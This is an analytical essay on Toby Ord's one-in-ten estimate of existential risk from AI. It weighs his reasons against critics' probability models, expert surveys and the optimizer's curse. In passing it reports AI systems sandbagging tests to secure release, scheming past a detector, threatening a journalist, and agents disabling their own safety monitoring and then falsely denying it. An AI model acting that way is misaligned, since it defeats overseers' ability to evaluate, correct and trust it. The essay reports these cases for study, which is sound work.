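That dependence led to his second reason, racing. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were already competing when Microsoft put an early version of GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing, in 2023. The chatbot threatened revenge on a journalist who had written a negative story about it. Ord thought it was simulating a character who would seek revenge, not really trying to get it. He was more worried by Google's response, which was to merge its two AI labs and rush its own models into products. He feared that companies this large understood the dangers less well than the labs did, and would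 make it harder for a lab to stop if it thought a system was too dangerous.

The third reason, government action, was the good news. Within 16 months the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China, 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and Britain and the United States had each set up a safety institute. Ord called this an amazing shift.

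Ord did not say how much weight each reason deserved. Apart from the possible slowdown near the human level, his reasons all concern whether people would keep control of AI. On that question, language models' knowledge of human values is reassuring and the race between companies is worrying, so "mixed" is a fair description of the evidence. But that description leaves out the other half of his calculation, the 50% chance of AGI, which he did not revisit.

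### "I'm not sure"

Ord's essays in the first half of 2025 were mainly about how AI improves. His page at Forethought, a research organisation where he is an affiliate, lists titles such as *The Scaling Paradox* and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. In an interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours that year, he explained that companies had improved their models mostly by training larger ones, but this seemed to be bringing smaller gains, so they had begun to let models compute for longer on each question. Training a larger model is mostly a one-off expense, whereas longer thinking costs money every time someone uses the model. Ord reckoned that if an advance equivalent to two more GPT generations came entirely from longer thinking, each use would cost about 10,000 times as much.

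High running costs could make it easier to keep control of AI. If the first superhuman system cost $10,000 an hour to run, nobody could run enough copies for a takeover, and researchers could study it for some years before it became cheap. Ord agreed when Wiblin suggested this, but said the price would not stay high forever.

In the same interview, Wiblin asked Ord whether the one in ten had gone up or down. "I'm not sure," Ord answered, adding that the direction had been easier to see for many of the other risks. He called it a gift that the easiest route to capable AI had turned out to be imitating human writing, and that the result was not an agent by default. Nobody had chosen this route because it was safe, so in the terms of his 2024 talk, it was a discovery about the risk, not a reduction that anyone had worked for. But Ord was still very concerned about racing, and thought there was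 evidence that companies would cut corners to win.

By November 2025 he was less comfortable about one of these gifts. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), a podcast interview, he explained that companies were now applying reinforcement learning to language models after their initial training. This was helping the models surpass human level in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but it was also making them "more like agents again", which he found sad. He described tests in which OpenAI's model o3 reasoned that it was being assessed and deliberately did badly, because it had been told that too high a score would stop its release. He also described OpenAI training a model not to scheme, after which the model still schemed but the detector no longer caught it.

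Researchers knew about this because the models reason in something close to plain English before they answer. Ord called that another gift, one that would have astonished him in 2020. He had written in the book that AI was the most speculative of the major risks. Asked whether it still was, he said the case was certainly less speculative now. He also said that AI might stall, or that aligning it might turn out not to be so hard.

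Ord named four main dangers: a takeover by an AI system, a takeover by people using one, weapons, such as engineered viruses, that AI helps someone make, and a gradual loss of power to AI systems that outcompete people economically. He did not know which was worst. The wider range complicates any comparison with 2020, when the AI row of his table was mainly about takeover by an AI system. If Ord published a new figure covering all four dangers, it could be higher than 10% simply because it covered more.

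### A date for AI, but no new risk

Ord came much closer to an update in March 2026, in an essay published by Forethought. *Broad Timelines* gives his probability distribution for the arrival of "transformative AI". He loosely defines this as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred years. He gives about a one-in-five chance that it arrives within five years.

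In the essay, Ord mainly argues that nobody should be confident of any narrow range of dates. He notes that the average Metaculus forecast fell from about 50 years until AGI to about five within five years, and that informed people still disagree widely. He compares people approaching AGI to hikers who can see a cloud clearly from below but cannot say exactly when they have entered it. He says it was already debatable whether current systems counted as AGI, which is one reason he forecasts a later and more dramatic threshold.

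He gave the same median in an interview recorded on 2 July 2026, which 80,000 Hours summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026). He argued there for a moratorium on superintelligence, which he prefers to a pause because people would have to make a case for lifting it. He also said that even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to roughly 80 million expected deaths. He chose a deliberately low number, for extinction alone, to show how little effort the world devotes to the problem, and was not revising his one-in-ten estimate.

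### His reasons against the record

Ord's talk is nearly three years old, and some of what he found reassuring in it has not lasted, most clearly his point that language models are not inherently agents. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view two months later. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Wiblin notes that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks. These results affect both halves of Ord's calculation. They make AGI look closer, and they show that companies will build agents as soon as they can, which weakens his hope of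 first getting a safe AGI that is not an agent.

Some of these agents have misbehaved. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) that the company had published 19 cases. ABC News described two more in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). In both, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. These cases should raise the half of the estimate that concerns control, though probably not by much, because capable but imperfect agents would cause similar incidents in many futures where people stay in charge, and because OpenAI found and published these cases.

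AI development has sped up, partly because AI now helps with the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to this help. Such a speed-up would bring AGI sooner, and Ord had told Wiblin in July that it could also make control harder, because research on capabilities might advance faster than research on safety, a scheming model might pass its aims on to the successor it helped to design, and society might miss the smaller accidents from which it usually learns. He thought a runaway "intelligence explosion" was unlikely, and a gradual speed-up less dangerous than the older scenario of a program rewriting itself overnight.

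Governments have become more willing to coerce AI companies but have agreed on little. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. In November, six countries and ten companies signed a declaration in Paris, but neither the United States nor China did. The declaration sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The June episode is mildly reassuring about control, since a government that can get a model withdrawn within days might be able to stop a dangerous one, but the declaration adds little.

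Overall, the changes since February 2024 look worse for control than the changes Ord described in the talk. The models still have knowledge of human values, and their readable reasoning is further good news. But Ord had also counted on the models not being agents and on a possible plateau near the human level, and both of those reasons for optimism are much weaker now.

### What an unchanged ten per cent implies

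Ord's March 2026 essay gives a number of his own that can be used to redo his calculation. If the 90th percentile of his distribution for the arrival of transformative AI is about a hundred years away, he thinks there is about a 90% chance that it arrives by roughly 2126. His original estimate covered the hundred years to about 2120, and Wiblin gives the upper end of the interval as "beyond 100 years", so the figure for that period may be slightly under 90%. In 2020 Ord's figure was 50%.

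| | Chance of such AI | Chance of losing control, given such AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord in 2020 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 2026 timeline, same chance of losing control | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| 2026 timeline, same total | 90% | 11% | 10% |

The 2020 figure was for AGI, while the newer one is for transformative AI, which also has to be changing the world. If anything, that makes the newer threshold harder to reach, so the comparison probably understates how far his view of AGI has moved.

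He therefore has to accept either that his estimate has risen to nearly one in five or that the chance of losing control has fallen by almost half. He does not seem to have said either, though his remarks about gifts suggest that he thinks the chance of losing control has fallen. A fall to 11% would halve the odds, from 1 to 4 down to 1 to 8, which requires only evidence that is twice as probable if people will keep control as if they will lose it. The discovery that AI systems learn human values from text, and reason in words that people can read, could well be evidence that strong. It is harder to believe that the evidence is still that favourable overall once it includes the return of agents, the scheming in tests and the faster race, all of which worry Ord.

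Ord's support for a moratorium isn't enough to determine how likely he thinks losing control is. Someone who put the chance at either 11% or 20% would have ample reason to want a moratorium.

### Too coarse to move?

Ord explained in 2024 that the numbers are rounded. They are, and the rounding means that almost no evidence would change the estimate. If "one in ten" means that 10% is the nearest power of ten, it covers about 3.2% to about 32%. To rise above that range, someone who starts at exactly 10% would need evidence more than four times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. To fall below it, they would need evidence that favors no catastrophe by a factor of about 3.4.

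Even the arrival of AGI would not change the rounded figure, since it would raise the estimate only to 20%, and the nearest power of ten would still be 10%. An estimate of the risk from AI that stays the same after people build AGI is not much use for tracking that risk. Rounding has the same effect elsewhere in the table, where Ord rated climate change and nuclear war equally at one in 1,000. In 2024 he thought climate change had become less dangerous and nuclear war more dangerous, yet their rounded figures would still be equal.

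Rounding is also a weaker excuse for AI than for the small risks. Ord's table includes a one in 30 and a one in 50, so he could easily have written "one in five". If his estimate for AI rose to 18% and the others stayed the same, the book's headline figure, his total for all the risks, would rise from one in six to about one in four.

Even so, there is a good case for leaving the number alone. Ord published it to tell readers whether AI belonged with asteroids, at one in a million, or with risks that could plausibly end humanity's prospects within their grandchildren's lifetimes. Nothing since 2020 has moved AI out of the second group. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, he still said that AI posed the greatest risk, at least for this decade. A government should not behave very differently if the risk is 18% rather than 10%. The estimate also accounted for some of what has happened since, because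 Ord had assumed in 2020 that people would notice the danger and respond.

Frequent revision might not have served readers better. Suppose Ord had cut his estimate to 6% in 2023, when the leading systems were chatbots that did not act on their own, and raised it to 12% in 2025, when companies turned them back into agents. He would have ended up close to his original 10%, and newspapers would have reported each new figure as if it were a measurement. "I'm not sure" is a more honest answer than either figure if the considerations support opposite conclusions and he has no good way to weigh them.

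That defence works better for the total than for its parts. In 2026 Ord published a full probability distribution for when transformative AI will arrive, with a median and an interval, even though he thinks the most accurate short answer is that nobody knows. He could do the same for the chance that people lose control once it arrives. He last gave a figure for that, 20%, in March 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

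## Critics who say the number is too high or too low

Several critics have offered their own figures, arguing that Ord's is too high or too low. They accept that people can estimate the risk, unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, who think nobody can defend any particular probability. Their estimates run from about one in five million to near certainty. Most of that spread comes from disagreement about whether AGI, once it arrives, would seek power over people, could get it, and would keep it.

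### Fodor's three extra steps

James Fodor, who reviewed *The Precipice* at length on the EA Forum in 2020, kept Ord's 50% chance of AGI within the century. He replaced the 20% with three steps: the AI gains the power to take over, it has a reason to do so, and it then either wipes people out or stays in charge for good. He called each step unlikely and counted "unlikely" as 10%, so his total was

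0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005

or 0.05%, one two-hundredth of Ord's estimate.

Ord had cited Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan as people who started with one person's influence and gained a large share of the world's. Fodor answered that none of them did it by being unusually clever. They took over existing organisations by inspiring loyalty and fear, which he thought an AI without a body would struggle to do. He also objected that Ord assumes a system that maximises a reward, whereas people often settle for what is good enough. And if an AI did take over, Fodor saw no reason why its goals should stay fixed, so goals that were harmful at first might later change.

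Fodor's best point is about motive, and Ord conceded part of it in 2024 when he said that language models are not inherently agents. The 10% for permanence is much harder to accept. A system able to take control from eight billion people could probably keep it, and a change in the system's goals would not necessarily give control back. The step also includes extinction, which is permanent.

Fodor asked readers not to take his figures very seriously, and his total does depend heavily on the number he assigned to "unlikely". If he had counted it as 30%, his total would have been 1.35%, or 27 times as high, with no change to his arguments.

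### Whether an AI would want that much power

The philosopher David Thorstad writes a series of blog posts called "Exaggerating the risks". As he explained in *Blog update* (2023), the series disputes Ord's climate estimate directly but approaches AI through a different work, Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Thorstad's main target is the idea that almost any intelligent agent will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) he separates three claims that people often run together:

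1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would therefore be likely to pursue power.
3. They would pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The case for catastrophe depends on the last claim, which the first does not establish. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

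He then goes through the usual reasons for expecting AI to lack such scruples. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test drugs on them. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, which refused on the ground that its aim would be to save lives. In a real experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests. But that system was very simple, and Thorstad thinks broadly trained models are much less likely to make such mistakes.

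Thorstad also discusses a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Roughly, they show that if an agent's values are shuffled among the possible outcomes, keeping options open is better for the agent than being shut down under most shuffles. Thorstad replies that counting shuffles doesn't show what an agent is likely to want. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could rob, blackmail or murder her, and has only one way of helping her across, but this does not make most passers-by dangerous.

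This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence alone leads to takeover. The chatbot's refusal is weaker evidence because, as Thorstad himself observes, a system that did want power would be unlikely to tell people its plans. He also shows only that certain arguments for danger fall short, not that the danger is tiny. Yet when he reviewed Carlsmith's report, he gave the premise that alignment is difficult a probability of 0.1% and put the overall risk by 2070 at 0.00002%, or one in five million. To justify a figure that low, he would need strong positive evidence that AI will be safe.

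### The top of the list

Another objection is statistical and does not depend on how AI works. Anyone who ranks uncertain estimates should expect the highest one to be too high, because an overestimate helps an item reach the top, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. Similarly, the winning bidder at an auction is often the person who most overvalued the prize.

The blogger titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, built a simulation to see how large the effect might be:

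1. Draw 100 imaginary threats, each with a true probability of at least one in ten million. Small threats are much commoner than large ones. For every threat above a given size, there are about ten above a tenth of that size.
2. Multiply each true probability by a random error, which about two-thirds of the time is within a factor of 100 in either direction.
3. Pick the threat with the highest estimate and compare the estimate with the truth.
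4. Repeat the exercise several thousand times.

In one run, the top threat seemed to have a 6.64% chance of destroying humanity, when its true chance was 0.00002%. The median overestimate across all runs was about 60,000-fold. It fell to about 1,000-fold with ten threats, which is close to the number on Ord's list. In another version, half the threats were speculative and had much larger errors than the rest. The most alarming speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the most alarming well-understood one, but was really about a quarter as dangerous. titotal points out that Ord rates AI only 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war.

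In the comments, the user dan.pandori replied that the settings fully explained the result, because the true risks varied too little and the errors too much. titotal reran the simulation with more variation in the true risks and smaller errors, and still got a median overestimate of more than 100. Another commenter, Jack_S, objected that the simulation excludes serious threats by assumption and doesn't let anyone learn from evidence. He added that several people had independently identified AI as a danger, often long before anyone ranked it against other risks.

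Jack_S is right about the assumption. With titotal's original settings, the chance that even one of the 100 threats has a true probability of 10% or more is about one in 10,000, so the simulation all but rules out Ord's estimate before anyone makes it. How far an estimate should then fall depends mostly on the size of the errors. If a typical error is a factor of f, the median true risk behind an estimate is roughly the estimate multiplied by e^(−(ln f)²), provided the result stays well above the minimum. For an estimate of 10%, this gives:

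| Typical error | Median true risk |
|---|---|
| A factor of 3, as Ord allows | 3% |
| A factor of 10 | 0.05% |
| A factor of 100, as titotal assumes | Less than one in a million |

So even if Ord's errors are no larger than he allows, the argument is a reason to lower his estimate somewhat. titotal infers larger errors from how widely people's answers vary. titotal reports in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI experts who estimated the chance of extinction within five years gave answers from one in 100 billion to one in ten. That range includes answers from people who had thought about the question for a few minutes, so it may exaggerate the errors of someone who has studied it for years.

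### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith offers the best-known alternative to Ord's calculation. He divided the argument for AI catastrophe into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment had superforecasters estimate the same probabilities, with funding from Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy.

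| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI that plans and acts strategically, at a feasible cost | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 25% |
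| This grows until all of humanity has lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **0.2%** |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith on each of the first three premises. They thought powerful AI was more likely and alignment harder, but they did not expect the failures to spread to all of humanity. Their 40% on the last premise is puzzling. Carlsmith considers it largely a question of ethics, on which forecasters have no special skill. Using his 95% instead would raise the product of their estimates only to 0.5%.

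Grouping the later premises together makes it possible to compare these answers with Ord's two factors.

| | Period ends | Chance of such AI | Chance of catastrophe, given such AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2120 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Carlsmith | 2070 | 65% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Superforecasters | 2070 | 80% | 0.26% | 0.2% |
| Fodor | about 2120 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.05% |

Carlsmith's total was closer to Ord's than it looks, because it covered a period half as long. Ord's 10%, spread evenly over the century, comes to about 5.1% by 2070. Carlsmith's later figure of more than 10%, reported in *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, is a stronger claim than Ord's, since it has an earlier deadline and covers fewer dangers. Under *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, Carlsmith wrote that he was addressing only "a very specific type of worry".

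Carlsmith accepted that he had to move a little towards the superforecasters' view, because he would have become more confident in his own if they had agreed with him. He did not move far, because he found their written arguments unpersuasive and was unsure how much their track records counted on questions with such distant deadlines.

### The case for near certainty

The LessWrong post *Why is Toby Ord's likelihood of human extinction due to AI* compares Ord with the much more pessimistic Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work. Several replies disputed that Ord's estimate was unusually low. One said the average estimate in a survey of people working on long-term AI risk was closer to Ord's than to MIRI's. Another denied that 10% was optimistic and asked how people would react if astronomers gave an asteroid a 10% chance of hitting the Earth in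 2082.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which collects well-known people's estimates, puts Yudkowsky's above 95%. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, he thinks humanity's response is inadequate in so many ways that fixing any one of them would hardly help. He pictures the chance of success as an S-shaped curve, with humanity near the bottom. An improvement that doubles the odds of survival would raise a 0.1% chance to only 0.2%, but a 50% chance to 67%. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agreed that the risk by 2070 was at least 5% but called that number much too low and put his own above 77%.

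Soares expects people to handle the problem incompetently and respond badly even to clear warnings. The record since 2020 partly supports him, given how fast the companies have raced one another. But near certainty leaves almost no room for good luck, and there has been some, such as models whose reasoning people can read. Many worried researchers give much lower estimates. Irving says about 50%, and the same page lists 20% for Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and 19% for Katja Grace.

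### Whether more steps mean a lower answer

Soares and Yudkowsky also object to Carlsmith's method of multiplying the probabilities of several steps, because the product shrinks quickly. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* points out that five steps at 90% each give 59%, and five at 80% give about 33%. Someone who avoids extreme figures at every step can therefore reach a low final probability without noticing, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

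Splitting a claim does no harm if each probability correctly assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but that is hard to do. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and three things must go wrong for there to be a catastrophe. Each has a 90% chance if alignment is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Considered separately, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying those gives 12.5%. The correct answer is

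0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 36.5%

because once one thing has gone wrong, alignment is probably hard, and the next failure becomes likelier. The three probabilities should have been 50%, 82% and 89%.

The answers to Carlsmith's questions show signs of this mistake. When asked directly for the chance of catastrophe, the superforecasters said 1%, about five times the product of their answers. Some of that gap may come from multiplying medians from different people. But Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who reviewed the report, also gave answers that multiply to less than his overall estimate (44% compared with 65%). Fodor's estimate is more vulnerable to the mistake than either of these, because he treated his steps as roughly independent. Jenner, discussing a similar model on the EA Forum, thought that a single careful person who knew about the mistake might still get reasonable results.

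The same objection applies to arguments for doom. Soares thinks *survival* requires many things to go right. If it requires five, each with a 60% chance, multiplying those chances gives humanity about an 8% chance of surviving. That figure is too low if a world that gets one of them right is more likely to get the others right.

Ord's calculation has only two factors, so it is less vulnerable to this mistake, but nobody can tell which part of his 20% to dispute. The objection also can't fully explain the gap between him and the superforecasters, because their direct answer of 1% is still about a fifth of what his estimate implies for the same period.

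### What AI researchers have said since 2016

Since Ord's book came out, the research group AI Impacts has repeated the 2016 survey that he relied on. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* covered 2,778 researchers. Another round followed in 2024, but in October 2025 its organiser wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the results were still to come.

In the 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers answered a question about how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This wording is much closer to Ord's event than the 2016 wording. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). When the question specified the next hundred years, the mean was 14.4%.

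Ord's 10% lies between the median and the mean, so both he and his critics can cite this survey. The mean is well above the median because a minority of respondents gave very large figures. A reader who thinks every respondent is equally likely to be right should adopt the mean, while one who suspects the largest answers were careless might prefer the median. Neither figure deserves much weight if the respondents had not thought about the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety.

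The wording of a question can affect the result far more than the choice of average. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5%. When the question asked for a "1 in X" chance, the median was about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Some people evidently use 5% to mean "small". AI researchers are more used to probabilities than most people, but their round answers may show the same effect.

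Estimates also depend on who is asked. The organisers of a public event on AI catastrophe at Harvard asked the audience a version of the 2023 question, reworded to ask about "unimpeded" AI development, and the median answer before the event was around 50%. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed 241 models from 33 developers. Their agreement with Ord provides little independent support for his estimate, because the models learned from text in which people quote his figure and others like it.

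### Two per cent and ten per cent

Ord replies to moderate critics that an estimate of 1% or 2% is close to his own in terms of the evidence and calls for much the same action. He writes in the book, comparing 1% with 10%, that "an existential risk of either probability would be a key global priority".

He is right about the evidence. A fairly ordinary medical test, one that detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 17% of healthy people, provides about as much as it takes to move from 10% to 2%. Two independent tests of that quality would take someone from 10% to 0.4%. But the reply does not cover the critics who go much lower:

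| Estimate | Likelihood ratio needed to reach it from 10% |
|---|---|
| 2% | 5.4 |
| 0.4% | 28 |
| 0.05% (Fodor) | 222 |
| 0.00002% (Thorstad) | More than 500,000 |

Whether 10% and 2% call for the same action depends on what the action costs. A research programme that removed a tenth of the risk from AI would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe by 0.04 percentage points even if that risk were only 0.4%. That reduction equals 40% of Ord's estimate for nuclear war and would be worth a great deal of money. Thorstad, though sceptical, wrote under his *Blog update* that even a 1% chance of extinction this century should be frightening.

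A moratorium is different because it could do harm as well as good. Suppose a moratorium would halve the risk from AI but delay technologies that would have cut other existential risks by one percentage point. Someone who puts the AI risk at 10% should support it, because they would expect it to cut that risk by five points and leave other risks one point higher. At 2%, the two effects would cancel out. At 0.4%, the moratorium would increase the total risk. Ord now favours a moratorium on superintelligence, so a fivefold difference in the estimate may matter more to his position than it did when he wrote the book.

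The factor also changes which risk ranks first. At 2%, AI would fall below engineered pandemics in Ord's table, and at 0.4% it would be only four times as dangerous as climate change. The book's main thesis is that humanity cannot survive many centuries of such risk. Fodor says this thesis depends on the size of the AI estimate, but he is only partly right, because Ord's total would still be about one in eleven with AI at 0.4%.

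Treating every factor of five as unimportant eventually becomes absurd, because seven such factors multiplied together roughly equal the ratio between Ord's estimates for AI and asteroids. He writes in the book that differences between risks make it extremely important to put effort into the right ones.
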